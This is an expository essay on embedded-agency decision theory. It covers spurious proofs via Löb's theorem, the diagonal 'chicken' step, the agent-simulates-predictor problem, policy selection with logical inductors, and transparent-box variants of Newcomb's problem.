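In logic, a statement of the form "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Since the agent one-boxes, "A() = 2" is false, so "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" is true. But the statement would also be true if it gave the payoff as 0 or a billion. The agent therefore compares its options using statements that, for every action it doesn't take, would be true with any payoff. Only the statement about the action it takes has a true premise, and the agent makes that premise true by acting on the statement.

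A false premise can mislead the agent about payoffs only if the agent can prove that the premise is false. If PA had a short proof that A() isn't 2, the agent could prove that two-boxing yields any given payoff, including an enormous one. It would then two-box, making A() equal 2, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, no proof that A() isn't 2 is short enough for the agent to use.

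One might think that the agent could easily find one. It knows its own code, and it has proved that one-boxing pays more. Why can't it conclude that it will one-box, and therefore that A() isn't 2? A commenter on the post worked out the answer. The agent would have to know that its search won't also turn up a proof of some higher payoff for two-boxing. That is true if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency. (Some philosophers hold, for quite different reasons, that agents can't predict their own choices while deciding.)

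The protection depends on the agent finishing its search and taking the highest payoff it has found. An agent that accepts the first proof it finds may even choose the smaller of two banknotes.

### The $5 and $10 problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describe an agent that may take either $5 or $10 and only wants money. The world program returns whatever the agent takes:

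```
def U():
    return A()

def A():
    for each proof in PA, up to a large maximum length:
        if it proves "if A() = 5, then U() = x,
                      and if A() = 10, then U() = y"
           for some x greater than y: return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more. Surprisingly, such a proof exists. Let X be the statement "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

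Suppose PA proves X. Then the agent's search, if it is long enough, finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and the agent takes the $5. The first half of X is now true, because U() returns 5. The second half is true as well, because its premise "A() = 10" is false. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. (Since the search has a maximum length, a strict derivation uses the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

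This is a spurious proof. It is valid, and PA hasn't proved anything false. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 pays nothing, which is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent has made no logical mistake to discover.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 a default and the $5 the response to a proof. A fairer agent would accept any proof of what both actions pay and take the action that pays more. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the natural proof that taking each note pays its face value is very short. But a more complicated world program can make the natural proof long without lengthening the spurious one, which doesn't depend on what the program does if the agent takes the $10.

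The search order can also mislead an agent that has an oracle. In *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), the agent asks, for each action, whether PA proves that it leads to a certain payoff. It tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and accepts the first one that PA proves. Suppose the agent tries $0 first for taking the $10, and $5 first for taking the $5. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, so the agent would accept that payoff and take the $5. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then it won't". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

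Now suppose the agent first looks for a proof that taking the $10 pays $10. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, PA would also prove this payoff, and the agent would take it. The derivation therefore fails, and the agent ends up with $10. Benson-Tilsen argues that Löb's theorem alone doesn't produce the error, because PA must also be able to prove enough about the order of the search to show which proof the agent will use.

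A program that supplies an agent's proofs could exploit this weakness. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and constructs an agent that relies on a separate program for its proofs. The agent checks every proof, so it never acts on an invalid one. But the supplier looks only for a proof that the action paying $5 is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent takes $5 when it could have had $10. Slepnev concludes that a proof searcher must do more than supply valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead such an agent to choose any action.

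Vladimir_Nesov shows how the same thing could happen in Newcomb's problem. An inference system might happen to list "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" before anything else. An agent that accepts these statements two-boxes, which makes both of them true. It two-boxes because it accepted a useless statement about one-boxing before finding the proof that one-boxing pays a million, not because of dominance.

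The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. The expected-payoff argument needs the probability that the box is full given that the agent one-boxes. If the agent is certain it will two-box, calculating that probability requires dividing zero by zero, a problem Demski and Garrabrant point out for conditional probabilities in general.

People often suggest that no real agent can be certain of its own action, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that hardware failures are a poor guide to what an action would normally lead to. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It might then expect disaster if it turned right, because it would be damaged, and so keep turning left.

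A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed giving the agent a small chance of acting at random. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether the predictor's copy of the agent acts at random in the same way. If the agent and its copy randomize independently, an agent that expects to two-box will think that if it one-boxed by accident, the predictor would probably still have predicted two-boxing and left the box empty, so one-boxing looks worthless. If their random actions always match, one-boxing looks worth a million, but Slepnev considered that assumption too strong.

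### The diagonal step

Slepnev and Nesov's 2011 repair, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, makes sure that the agent can't prove that it will avoid any action. The agent has a provability oracle for a formal system S, which could be PA. Its program has three parts:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() is not a": return a       # diagonal step
    for each action a:
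        find a payoff u such that
            S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u"
        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest payoff found
```

The diagonal step resembles the contrarian agent's strategy, but the agent applies it to proofs about its own action. If S proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent immediately takes it. Nesov had formulated this rule in April 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and the post calls it playing chicken with the universe.

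To show that this agent one-boxes, the post proves two lemmas about the Newcomb program in which the predictor calls A().

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both statements follow from the text of U(), as before.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it doesn't prove any other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". By Lemma 1, S also proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000. U() can't return both values, so S would prove that A() isn't 1. The diagonal step would then make the agent take an action that S had proved it wouldn't take, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument works for any other wrong payoff and for two-boxing.

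So the agent finds a payoff of $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and no others. It returns 1, the box is full, and it collects the $1,000,000. The order of the search no longer matters, because there are no spurious proofs to find.

If S is sound, the diagonal step never triggers an action. The oracle reports that S has no proof against either action, and the agent then compares payoffs. The step works by ruling out certain proofs, much as the contrarian's code ruled out a correct prediction.

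A commenter objected that the result seems to contradict itself, because proving that the agent returns 1 also proves that it doesn't return 2, which should trigger the diagonal step. But only a proof in S triggers that step, and this proof isn't in S because Lemma 2 assumes that S is sound, which S can't prove about itself. If S is PA, one can carry out the argument in a stronger system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. People who accept the stronger system can therefore know what the agent will do without affecting its choice.

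Another reader asked why anyone needs all this when a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that the same agent works for many different world programs, such as the $5 and $10 problem, where it takes the $10.

A third proposal was to leave out the diagonal step and have the agent ignore any action that S proves it won't take. Nesov pointed out that a proof in S could then settle the decision by itself. If S proved that the agent two-boxes, the agent would ignore one-boxing and two-box, even if there were also a proof that one-boxing pays more. The agent would be relying on a prediction of its action when it should be working out which action to take.

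Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to think something like the diagonal step is unavoidable. For agents that use an oracle and accept the first payoff PA proves, only one search order guarantees the best action in every world of the kind considered. The agent must first check, for every action, whether PA proves that it yields the highest possible payoff, or an imaginary infinite payoff if there is no highest. Any proof that the agent will avoid an action would then make that action look as good as possible, which has the same effect as a diagonal step. Slepnev's 2010 agent got the same protection by taking the highest payoff it could find.

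### A version without an oracle

Without an oracle, an agent that halts can't keep its action unprovable, because PA proves the output of every such program. In Vladimir_Nesov's 2012 version, the agent only has to avoid proving its action before it decides.

The agent searches proofs in order of length. Let L be long enough to include the natural proofs of both payoffs in Lemma 1, and let N be the number of steps the agent needs to check every proof of length L or less. After N steps, the agent has found both natural proofs and can decide. The finite diagonal step makes the agent run its proof search for N steps before it acts. If it finds a proof that predicts its own action, it acts against the prediction. If the system is sound, the search finds no such proof, so the agent can't learn what it will do before it decides.

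This doesn't yet rule out every spurious proof. The agent might prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" within N steps without having proved that A() isn't 1. But it could combine this proof with the natural proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Each has length at most L, so together they prove that A() isn't 1 in a proof only slightly longer than 2L.

Nesov therefore replaces N with a larger number M, enough steps to check all proofs of that combined length. If the agent could find a spurious proof within N steps, it would also find the proof against one-boxing within M steps, and the diagonal step would make it one-box. But a sound system can't prove that the agent won't one-box if it does. So the agent finds no spurious proofs while it is deciding, and it one-boxes. The guarantee is the same as with an oracle, but the agent's programmer has to know L.

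A commenter called endoself pointed out that N is part of the agent's program, so changing it could change how long proofs about the agent have to be. Raising N might then raise L, which would require a larger N, and so on. Nesov agreed that this could happen, but it doesn't in his example because the natural proofs never mention how the agent works. In general, L has to be an upper limit that still holds after M has been chosen and written into the program.

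### What the results assume

Both versions assume that the formal system is sound, that the agent has the full source code of itself and the world, and that the payoff depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Slepnev calls problems that meet the last condition "fair", though he has no strong argument that his formal version captures the idea. A world program could instead reward agents for having particular source code, and every way of deciding does badly in some world of this kind. With an oracle, S must also be able to prove that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, since otherwise the two calls to A() might differ.

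The predictor in these results finds out what the agent does by calling A(). Suppose that it instead fills the box only if S proves that the agent one-boxes. If S is sound, the agent with the oracle then can't get the million, even if it one-boxes. A proof that A() is 1 would also give a proof that A() isn't 2, and the diagonal step would then make the agent two-box, so a sound S can't contain such a proof. The step that prevents S from proving what the agent will do therefore also prevents a predictor that relies on S from predicting it.

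The agent without an oracle can do better, because PA does prove what it will do, even if the proof is too long for the agent to find in time. Suppose the predictor has a provability oracle and fills the box if PA proves "A() = 1". Let the agent search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It can then prove both payoffs:

- If A() = 1, then PA proves this, since the agent halts. The box is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000.
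- If A() = 2, then PA proves that instead. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that A() = 1. The box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

With a long enough finite diagonal step, the agent finds these payoffs and no spurious ones. It one-boxes, PA proves that it does, and the predictor fills the box. The agent and the predictor each reason correctly about the other without running it.

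Here the proofs of the payoffs do mention the agent's text, so endoself's worry applies. But a program can state an enormous limit in a few characters, for example as a power of a power of 10, so the limit can grow much faster than the length of the proofs it has to cover.

According to Vladimir_Nesov, the agent must be unable to prove what it will do, but it should still be able to prove what would follow from a given action. This helps explain why the approach works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can cooperate if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", without first proving that it will cooperate. Making everything unpredictable would hurt both players.

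### Criticism of the diagonal step

Benson-Tilsen calls the diagonal step "not wholly satisfactory", since the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the step. The step is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

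Chris Leong argues in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* that the step fails to block some spurious proofs. Suppose an agent is going to take $5 instead of $10, and scans of its brain let us prove that a perfect predictor will forecast this. We needn't have proved anything about the choice itself. But if the agent takes the $10, the predictor must also have forecast that, which contradicts the forecast we proved. Anything follows from this contradiction, including that the $10 is worthless.

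This objection seems mistaken, at least for the agent with an oracle. If taking the $10 leads to a contradiction, the system has proved that the agent won't take it. The diagonal step responds to any such proof, whether the proof relies on a brain scan, a predictor or the agent's code. The finite version does too if its limit is high enough. Leong's more general complaint is harder to answer. He calls the step a "hack" that removes one kind of contradiction without explaining how we should reason about actions the agent doesn't take.

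*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) addresses this more general problem. A counterpossible is a claim about what would happen if something logically impossible were true, such as a program returning 2 when its code makes it return 1. A reader of the 2011 post suggested treating such a claim about an action as spurious if the easiest way to prove it was to prove that the agent won't take the action. Slepnev replied that altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this test.

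An example by Sam Eisenstat creates a deeper problem, because the misleading claim doesn't depend on a proof that the agent will avoid the action. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this action yields 10, and action 2 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, action 1 looks better.

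But the agent takes action 2. If PA proved that action 1 pays 10, the agent would take action 1. PA would then prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, this could happen only if PA were inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

PA doesn't prove that the agent will avoid action 1, because that would again amount to proving its own consistency. A diagonal step searches only for proofs that the agent will avoid an action, so it would find none here. Eisenstat argues that we should trust the intuition that taking action 1 wouldn't really lead to a payoff of 0, even though PA proves that this payoff follows.

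## Why can a stronger reasoner do worse against a weaker predictor?

Spurious proofs mislead an agent about its own actions, but an agent can also lose money by proving something true about the predictor. If it has enough computing power to work out the prediction, it may treat the contents of the opaque box as settled and take both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty.

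This problem is usually called "agent simulates predictor". Gary Drescher described it in April 2010 on a decision theory mailing list, and Slepnev published it on LessWrong in 2011.

### Drescher's story

Drescher's predictor doesn't run the agent. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent uses updateless decision theory (UDT) and can run the predictor's entire program. The story has three steps:

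1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast now has probability 1, whichever action the agent considers. Two-boxing therefore pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes.
3. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000, and the forecast is correct. An agent that predictably one-boxed would have got $1,000,000.

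In the simplest program for Newcomb's problem, a UDT agent one-boxes because it can prove that the prediction follows from its own choice. Against the weaker predictor, it calculates the prediction directly, without reference to its choice. It then two-boxes because of the dominance argument, which UDT was supposed to avoid.

Slepnev's formal version shows how a weak predictor can foresee what a strong agent will do. The agent searches all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor searches only up to a much smaller length N, but its formal system has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's system is consistent. Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor can reason as follows, without yet knowing X:

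- The agent has time to run the predictor, so it will prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
- The agent will one-box only if it also proves that one-boxing pays at least X + 1,000.
- If it did one-box, its system would prove that it does, and would therefore prove two different values for its winnings. The system would be inconsistent.
- By the extra axiom, this can't happen, so the agent two-boxes.

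This argument is short even when the agent's search is long. In the contrarian case, the side that could finish its calculation won. In Slepnev's version, both sides finish, and the agent loses $999,000 because it has more computing power.

A similar problem arises in bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would pay nothing. The better predictor gets $1 and the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage.

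### LaVictoire's two models

A formal reasoner can be strong because it has strong axioms or because it can search through many proofs. Patrick LaVictoire built two models that separate these strengths. In each, one side searches proofs in set theory (ZFC) up to a length N, and the other searches proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) without a length limit. ZFC has stronger axioms than PA and proves that PA is sound.

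| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's search | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Agent's search | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs |
| Agent's choice | one-boxing | two-boxing |
| Opaque box | full | empty |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or that it two-boxes, and acts on the first such proof it finds. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and two-boxes if it finds none. Starting with the highest payoff serves the same purpose as a diagonal step, as in Benson-Tilsen's search order.

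Both results depend on the same lemma. Let B be a program that returns 1 or 2 and has a fixed limit on its running time. The lemma is that ZFC has a short proof of "B returns 1 if and only if PA proves that B returns 1".

The first half of the lemma holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that B returns 1, then B does return 1. The second half holds because PA proves the output of any program that halts, so if B returns 1, PA proves it. That PA proof may be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists. The ZFC proof stays short because writing down the time limit takes only about as many symbols as the limit has digits.

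In the agent-trusts-predictor case, the agent is the program with a time limit, so the lemma applies to it. If the agent one-boxes, PA proves that it does, the predictor fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it two-boxes, PA proves that, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. ZFC has short proofs of both payoffs.

The agent first looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that action, and ZFC would prove two different payoffs for that action. So if ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, and for the same reason ZFC has no proof that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent does find a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box. PA proves that the agent takes one box, so the predictor fills the box.

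**Agent simulates predictor.** Now the predictor has the time limit, and the lemma applies to the predictor's output. ZFC proves that the agent two-boxes by considering two cases:

- Suppose the box is full. By the lemma, PA proves that it is full, and therefore that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent looks for this payoff first, finds the proof and two-boxes.
- Suppose the box is empty. PA proves that it is empty, and therefore that two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it two-boxes.

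The argument must also rule out the case where PA proves a false payoff for an action and the agent then takes that action. ZFC rules this out by proving that PA is sound. The whole argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

In both models, the side that uses ZFC can reason about the other side's result without calculating it, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove how the prediction depends on its choice. When the predictor uses ZFC and the agent uses PA, the agent can still find out the prediction, but it has no reason to think that a different choice would have come with a different prediction.

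In one of the models, searching "all PA proofs" requires a provability oracle. When the agent trusts the predictor, the predictor's search always ends, because PA proves the action of any agent that halts. But an agent that simulates the predictor must establish that PA has no proof of a $1,001,000 payoff before it moves on to $1,000,000. An endless search can't establish this, so the agent needs the oracle. The agent that loses to an ordinary program is therefore an idealised one that no one could build.

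*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a follow-up by LaVictoire based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives both sides oracles. The side with ZFC can check whether a statement has a ZFC proof of any length. The other side gets a stronger oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle, and a stronger version of PA, with a new axiom for every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. The results are the same. The lemma still holds because a true statement of this form is now an axiom, a false one has a counterexample that PA can check, and ZFC proves the enlarged system sound.

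### Is two-boxing a mistake here?

The agent that simulates the predictor may be right to two-box, because it has no reason to trust the predictor. Its system, PA, can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor's reasoning is reliable.

LaVictoire acknowledged this argument but still found the result worrying. PA proves that if the agent one-boxes, it gets $0, but doesn't prove that if it one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000. Both statements are vacuously true because the agent two-boxes, which makes their premise false. He would have been less troubled if PA had proved both or neither, rather than only the one that makes one-boxing look worthless.

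The defence also doesn't explain the version with two oracles. "ZFC is consistent" means that no number codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction, and the agent's system has every true statement of this kind as an axiom. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent can prove that it is, but still two-boxes.

Proving that ZFC is sound wouldn't help either, if the agent can still work out the prediction. Suppose the predictor is limited again, and the agent has both its oracle and a sound system that proves ZFC sound. If the predictor found a proof that the agent two-boxes, the agent could confirm this by running the predictor, and would prove that it two-boxes. It would then accept "If A() = 1, then U() = 1,001,000", because the premise is provably false, and one-box. If the predictor found a proof of one-boxing, the agent would see that the box was full and two-box. In either case ZFC would have proved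 a falsehood, so the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The agent works this out, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

LaVictoire's successful agent therefore has to trust the predictor and also choose before it can find out the prediction. Its limit of N ensures that it chooses early enough.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a reason to think the two-boxer has made a mistake. Under this theory, a close relative of UDT, an agent that imagines making a different choice should also imagine changes in everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, and in nothing else. Drescher's predictor reasons about that procedure, so an agent that imagines one-boxing should also imagine a forecast of one-boxing. But the paper doesn't settle how an agent should identify such dependencies. An agent that has just run the predictor and seen its output needs a method that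 leads it to imagine a different output.

### Keeping the prediction out of reach

Vladimir_Nesov proposed applying the diagonal step to the prediction as well as to the agent's own action. His predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it finds no proof. If the predictor's proof system is sound, its predictions of one-boxing are always correct.

The agent spends M steps looking for a proof that the predictor will forecast one-boxing. If it finds one, it takes both boxes. The forecast would then be wrong, so if both systems are sound, the agent never finds such a proof within M steps. It may still prove the conditional "if I one-box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing" and take one box for that reason.

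Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, objected that if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, a record of its run proves this, and the proof is about as long as the run. An agent that can simulate the predictor will find the proof, and the diagonal step can prevent this only by stopping the predictor from forecasting one-boxing. Nesov replied that the agent finds the conditional proof early and acts on it before reaching the proof of the forecast, so M can be very small compared with the number of steps the agent could take. Deciding early might also make the agent simple enough for a weak predictor to analyse.

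This answers Dai's objection if the conditional proof exists and is short. Nobody had shown this when Nesov wrote, and he listed a proof that both sides one-box as an open problem. LaVictoire's successful agent has an easier task, because a predictor with an unlimited search will find a proof of whatever the agent does. Nesov's predictor finds only short proofs, so the agent would have to show that its one-boxing has a short proof.

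Dai also asked how the agent can tell which parts of the world are predictors whose output it should avoid proving. Nesov conceded that he hadn't offered a complete decision procedure, but suggested that the agent might avoid proving the outcome of any event, as long as it could still prove what would follow from each of its actions. On his view, controlling an event may just mean being able to predict it only by assuming one's own choice.

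### Choosing a policy first

An agent could also commit to a policy before it works out the prediction. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each thing the agent might learn. Soares and Fallenstein show why choosing a policy in advance can help. In their example, a blackmailer will release a computer virus only if he is confident that the agent will then pay him $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. He releases it against an agent that decides after seeing the virus, because that agent will pay, but not against an agent whose policy is to refuse.

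UDT already chooses policies in this way for things the agent observes. In Drescher's problem, however, the harmful information is the result of a calculation, and an agent has to calculate to choose anything. One of the two obstacles in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is the lack of a way to be "updateless" about computations.

An agent that hasn't finished a calculation needs a way to assign probabilities to the possible results. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does this, called a logical inductor. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what long-running programs will output, and improves these probabilities as it runs. It works like a betting market in which the prices are probabilities.

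abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses the inductor twice. (He is the Demski of *Embedded Agency*.) The agent first runs it for a short time, to stage f(n), where f(n) might be the logarithm of n. It uses these early probabilities to choose a policy. Then it runs the inductor to the much later stage n, and the policy determines how to act on what the inductor has learned by then.

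In his version of Drescher's problem, the predictor also runs an inductor, to a stage between f(n) and n. The agent chooses its policy at stage f(n), before it can see exactly what the predictor will do, and the predictor has enough time to work out that policy and respond to it. The agent can still expect a policy of one-boxing to lead to a full box, so its best policy is to one-box predictably, even after learning the forecast.

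The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor puts in the million whenever one-boxing is at least 95 per cent probable, the agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above 95 per cent, for an expected payoff of almost $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is proportional to the probability of one-boxing, the agent should always one-box.

This approach also removes the distinction between strong axioms and long searches. According to abramdemski, an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems, so only running time matters.

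f is hard to choose. If f(n) is too large, the agent learns the forecast before it chooses a policy, but if it is too small, the agent's early probabilities are too poor for it to choose sensibly. abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" and gives no rule for choosing f. *Predictable Exploration* proposes deciding at the earliest stage where one can do so sensibly, but adds that it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean. Martín Soto later argued in a comment that no general solution is possible, because an agent can know in advance which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its starting assumptions.

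In a related example, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never existing. To benefit from a policy of planting flowers, the agent must choose it before working out that it exists. That may be impossible if the agent's axioms already describe the agent.

Choosing policies early also fails on Troll Bridge, for any f that keeps growing. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5. But the agent sometimes acts at random in order to learn, and if it crosses on one of these occasions, a troll blows up the bridge, which makes crossing worth 0. If the agent had a proof that crossing is worth 0, it would cross only at random, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would indeed be worth 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing is worth 0, so it stays put. abramdemski presents this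 only as a proof sketch, and Paul Christiano doubted in a comment that it works.

Other theories have the same general aim. Asymptotic decision theory, which predates policy selection, also uses logical inductors, but *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* acknowledges that basic questions about the theory's performance are unsettled. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) rejects the usual assumption that a rational agent can do every calculation relevant to its choice. Drescher's problem gives another reason to question that assumption, since his agent does worse by completing a relevant calculation.

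### Is the problem unfair?

*Functional Decision Theory* rejects the charge that Newcomb's problem is as unfair as a problem that punishes all agents except those that choose the alphabetically first option. It argues that the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong doubts that this defence works for Drescher's problem, because a weak predictor can predict only agents that are simple enough.

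The agent's payoff depends on how it decides. An agent whose code just returns 1, meaning it one-boxes, gets the million from a weak predictor. An agent that one-boxes only after a calculation the predictor can't analyse may find the box empty. The problem is therefore unfair by Slepnev's definition, which allows only the agent's action to affect its payoff.

People who replied to Leong disagree about whether this matters. One lists three formal classes of fair problems for UDT and agrees that Drescher's problem belongs to none of them. Another considers a problem fair if it captures something real, as this one does about bargaining. (The same person claims credit for the number game, which Soares and Fallenstein attribute to Slepnev.) A third imagines a long series of such problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor that can use the results of all earlier rounds. Such a predictor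 will eventually learn any consistent policy, whatever the agent's code, so only the policy affects the payoffs.

The third reply makes the problem fair by changing it, since the predictor in Drescher's story has to be right the first time. But unlike a problem that rewards alphabetical choices, Drescher's problem doesn't favour an arbitrary type of agent. Any agent can get the million by making its one-boxing easy to prove, and an agent that can decide how much to calculate has some control over how easy the proof is.

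Vanessa Kosoy and abramdemski debated the repeated version in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy thinks decision theorists shouldn't simply give an agent a description of its situation, because a real agent has to learn it. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, a learning agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough leads to full boxes, and will settle on one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses the agent's code, the agent will settle on two-boxing.

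Kosoy doubted that the purely logical problem is fair. Her half-serious example of a weak predictor was a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a comment that it defects only because it knows its opponent will defect. No agent should cooperate with such a program, so at some point a predictor must be too weak to deserve one-boxing, which the other side conceded.

They still disagreed about an agent that has no future rounds to care about. According to abramdemski, this agent will two-box, even a weak predictor can foresee this, and the agent will do worse than a predictable one-boxer. Kosoy replied that one can't assume a much weaker predictor gets the first round right, because a stronger agent could deliberately act against its prediction. The agent would need a way to learn that the predictor is reliable. If it learned this by meeting many predictors in sequence,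 it would also learn that one-boxing leads to full boxes.

Recent work has not settled the dispute. LessWrong's topic page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists eight posts, the newest from about 2018. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) develops an approach to learning that Kosoy helped to found. Its description of Newcomb's problem includes a highly accurate predictor but doesn't specify how much computing power the predictor or the agent has. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reverses Drescher's arrangement by having the predictor simulate the agent's thoughts, and the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation.

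## Which changes to the prediction task make accuracy possible again?

A predictor that always answers cannot correctly forecast every agent's action, but it may succeed at a different task, such as predicting what the agent would do in one particular situation or giving a probability. Each change restores a kind of accuracy against some contrarian agents, but an accurate prediction then gives less information about what the agent will actually do.

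### Transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the agent doesn't need to calculate the prediction, because it can see whether the million is there. It then needs a policy, or decision rule, that covers both a full box and an empty one. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box. There are four possible decision rules:

| Decision rule | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Predictions that come true |
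|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one-boxes | one-boxes | one-boxing |
| Always two-box | two-boxes | two-boxes | two-boxing |
| One-box only if full | one-boxes | two-boxes | either |
| One-box only if empty | two-boxes | one-boxes | neither |

The last agent is a contrarian that needs no computing power. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the agent sees the million and takes both boxes. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent sees an empty box and takes only that. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the predictor also can't be right 99 per cent of the time with such an agent, since every forecast about the agent is wrong.

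One response, which they find in Meacham's *Binding and its consequences* (2010), is to ban agents from following such rules. The predictor still forecasts actions, but only for agents that don't defy its predictions. Even with the ban, an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full makes either prediction come true, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine what the predictor puts in the box.

MacDermott and colleagues prefer a repair that goes back to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing a full box. In code, the agent becomes a function of what it sees:

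```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A("full") == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    seen = "full" if opaque > 0 else "empty"
    if A(seen) == 1:                             # the choice
        return opaque
    return 1000 + opaque
```

The prediction no longer depends on what is in the box, because the first call always gives the agent the same input. For the agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty, A("full") returns 2, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent sees this, takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction that the agent would two-box if it saw a full box is correct, even though the agent actually one-boxes.

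The predictor therefore forecasts only what the agent does if the box is full. When the box is full, a correct prediction guarantees that the agent one-boxes. When it is empty, the prediction concerns a situation that didn't arise, and the agent may take one box or both. Nobody can then check the prediction by watching the agent, but anyone with the agent's code can check it by running A("full").

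The change also determines which prediction is correct when either one would come true. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full now gets the million. A predictor that left the box empty would be wrong under the changed task, even though the agent would then two-box.

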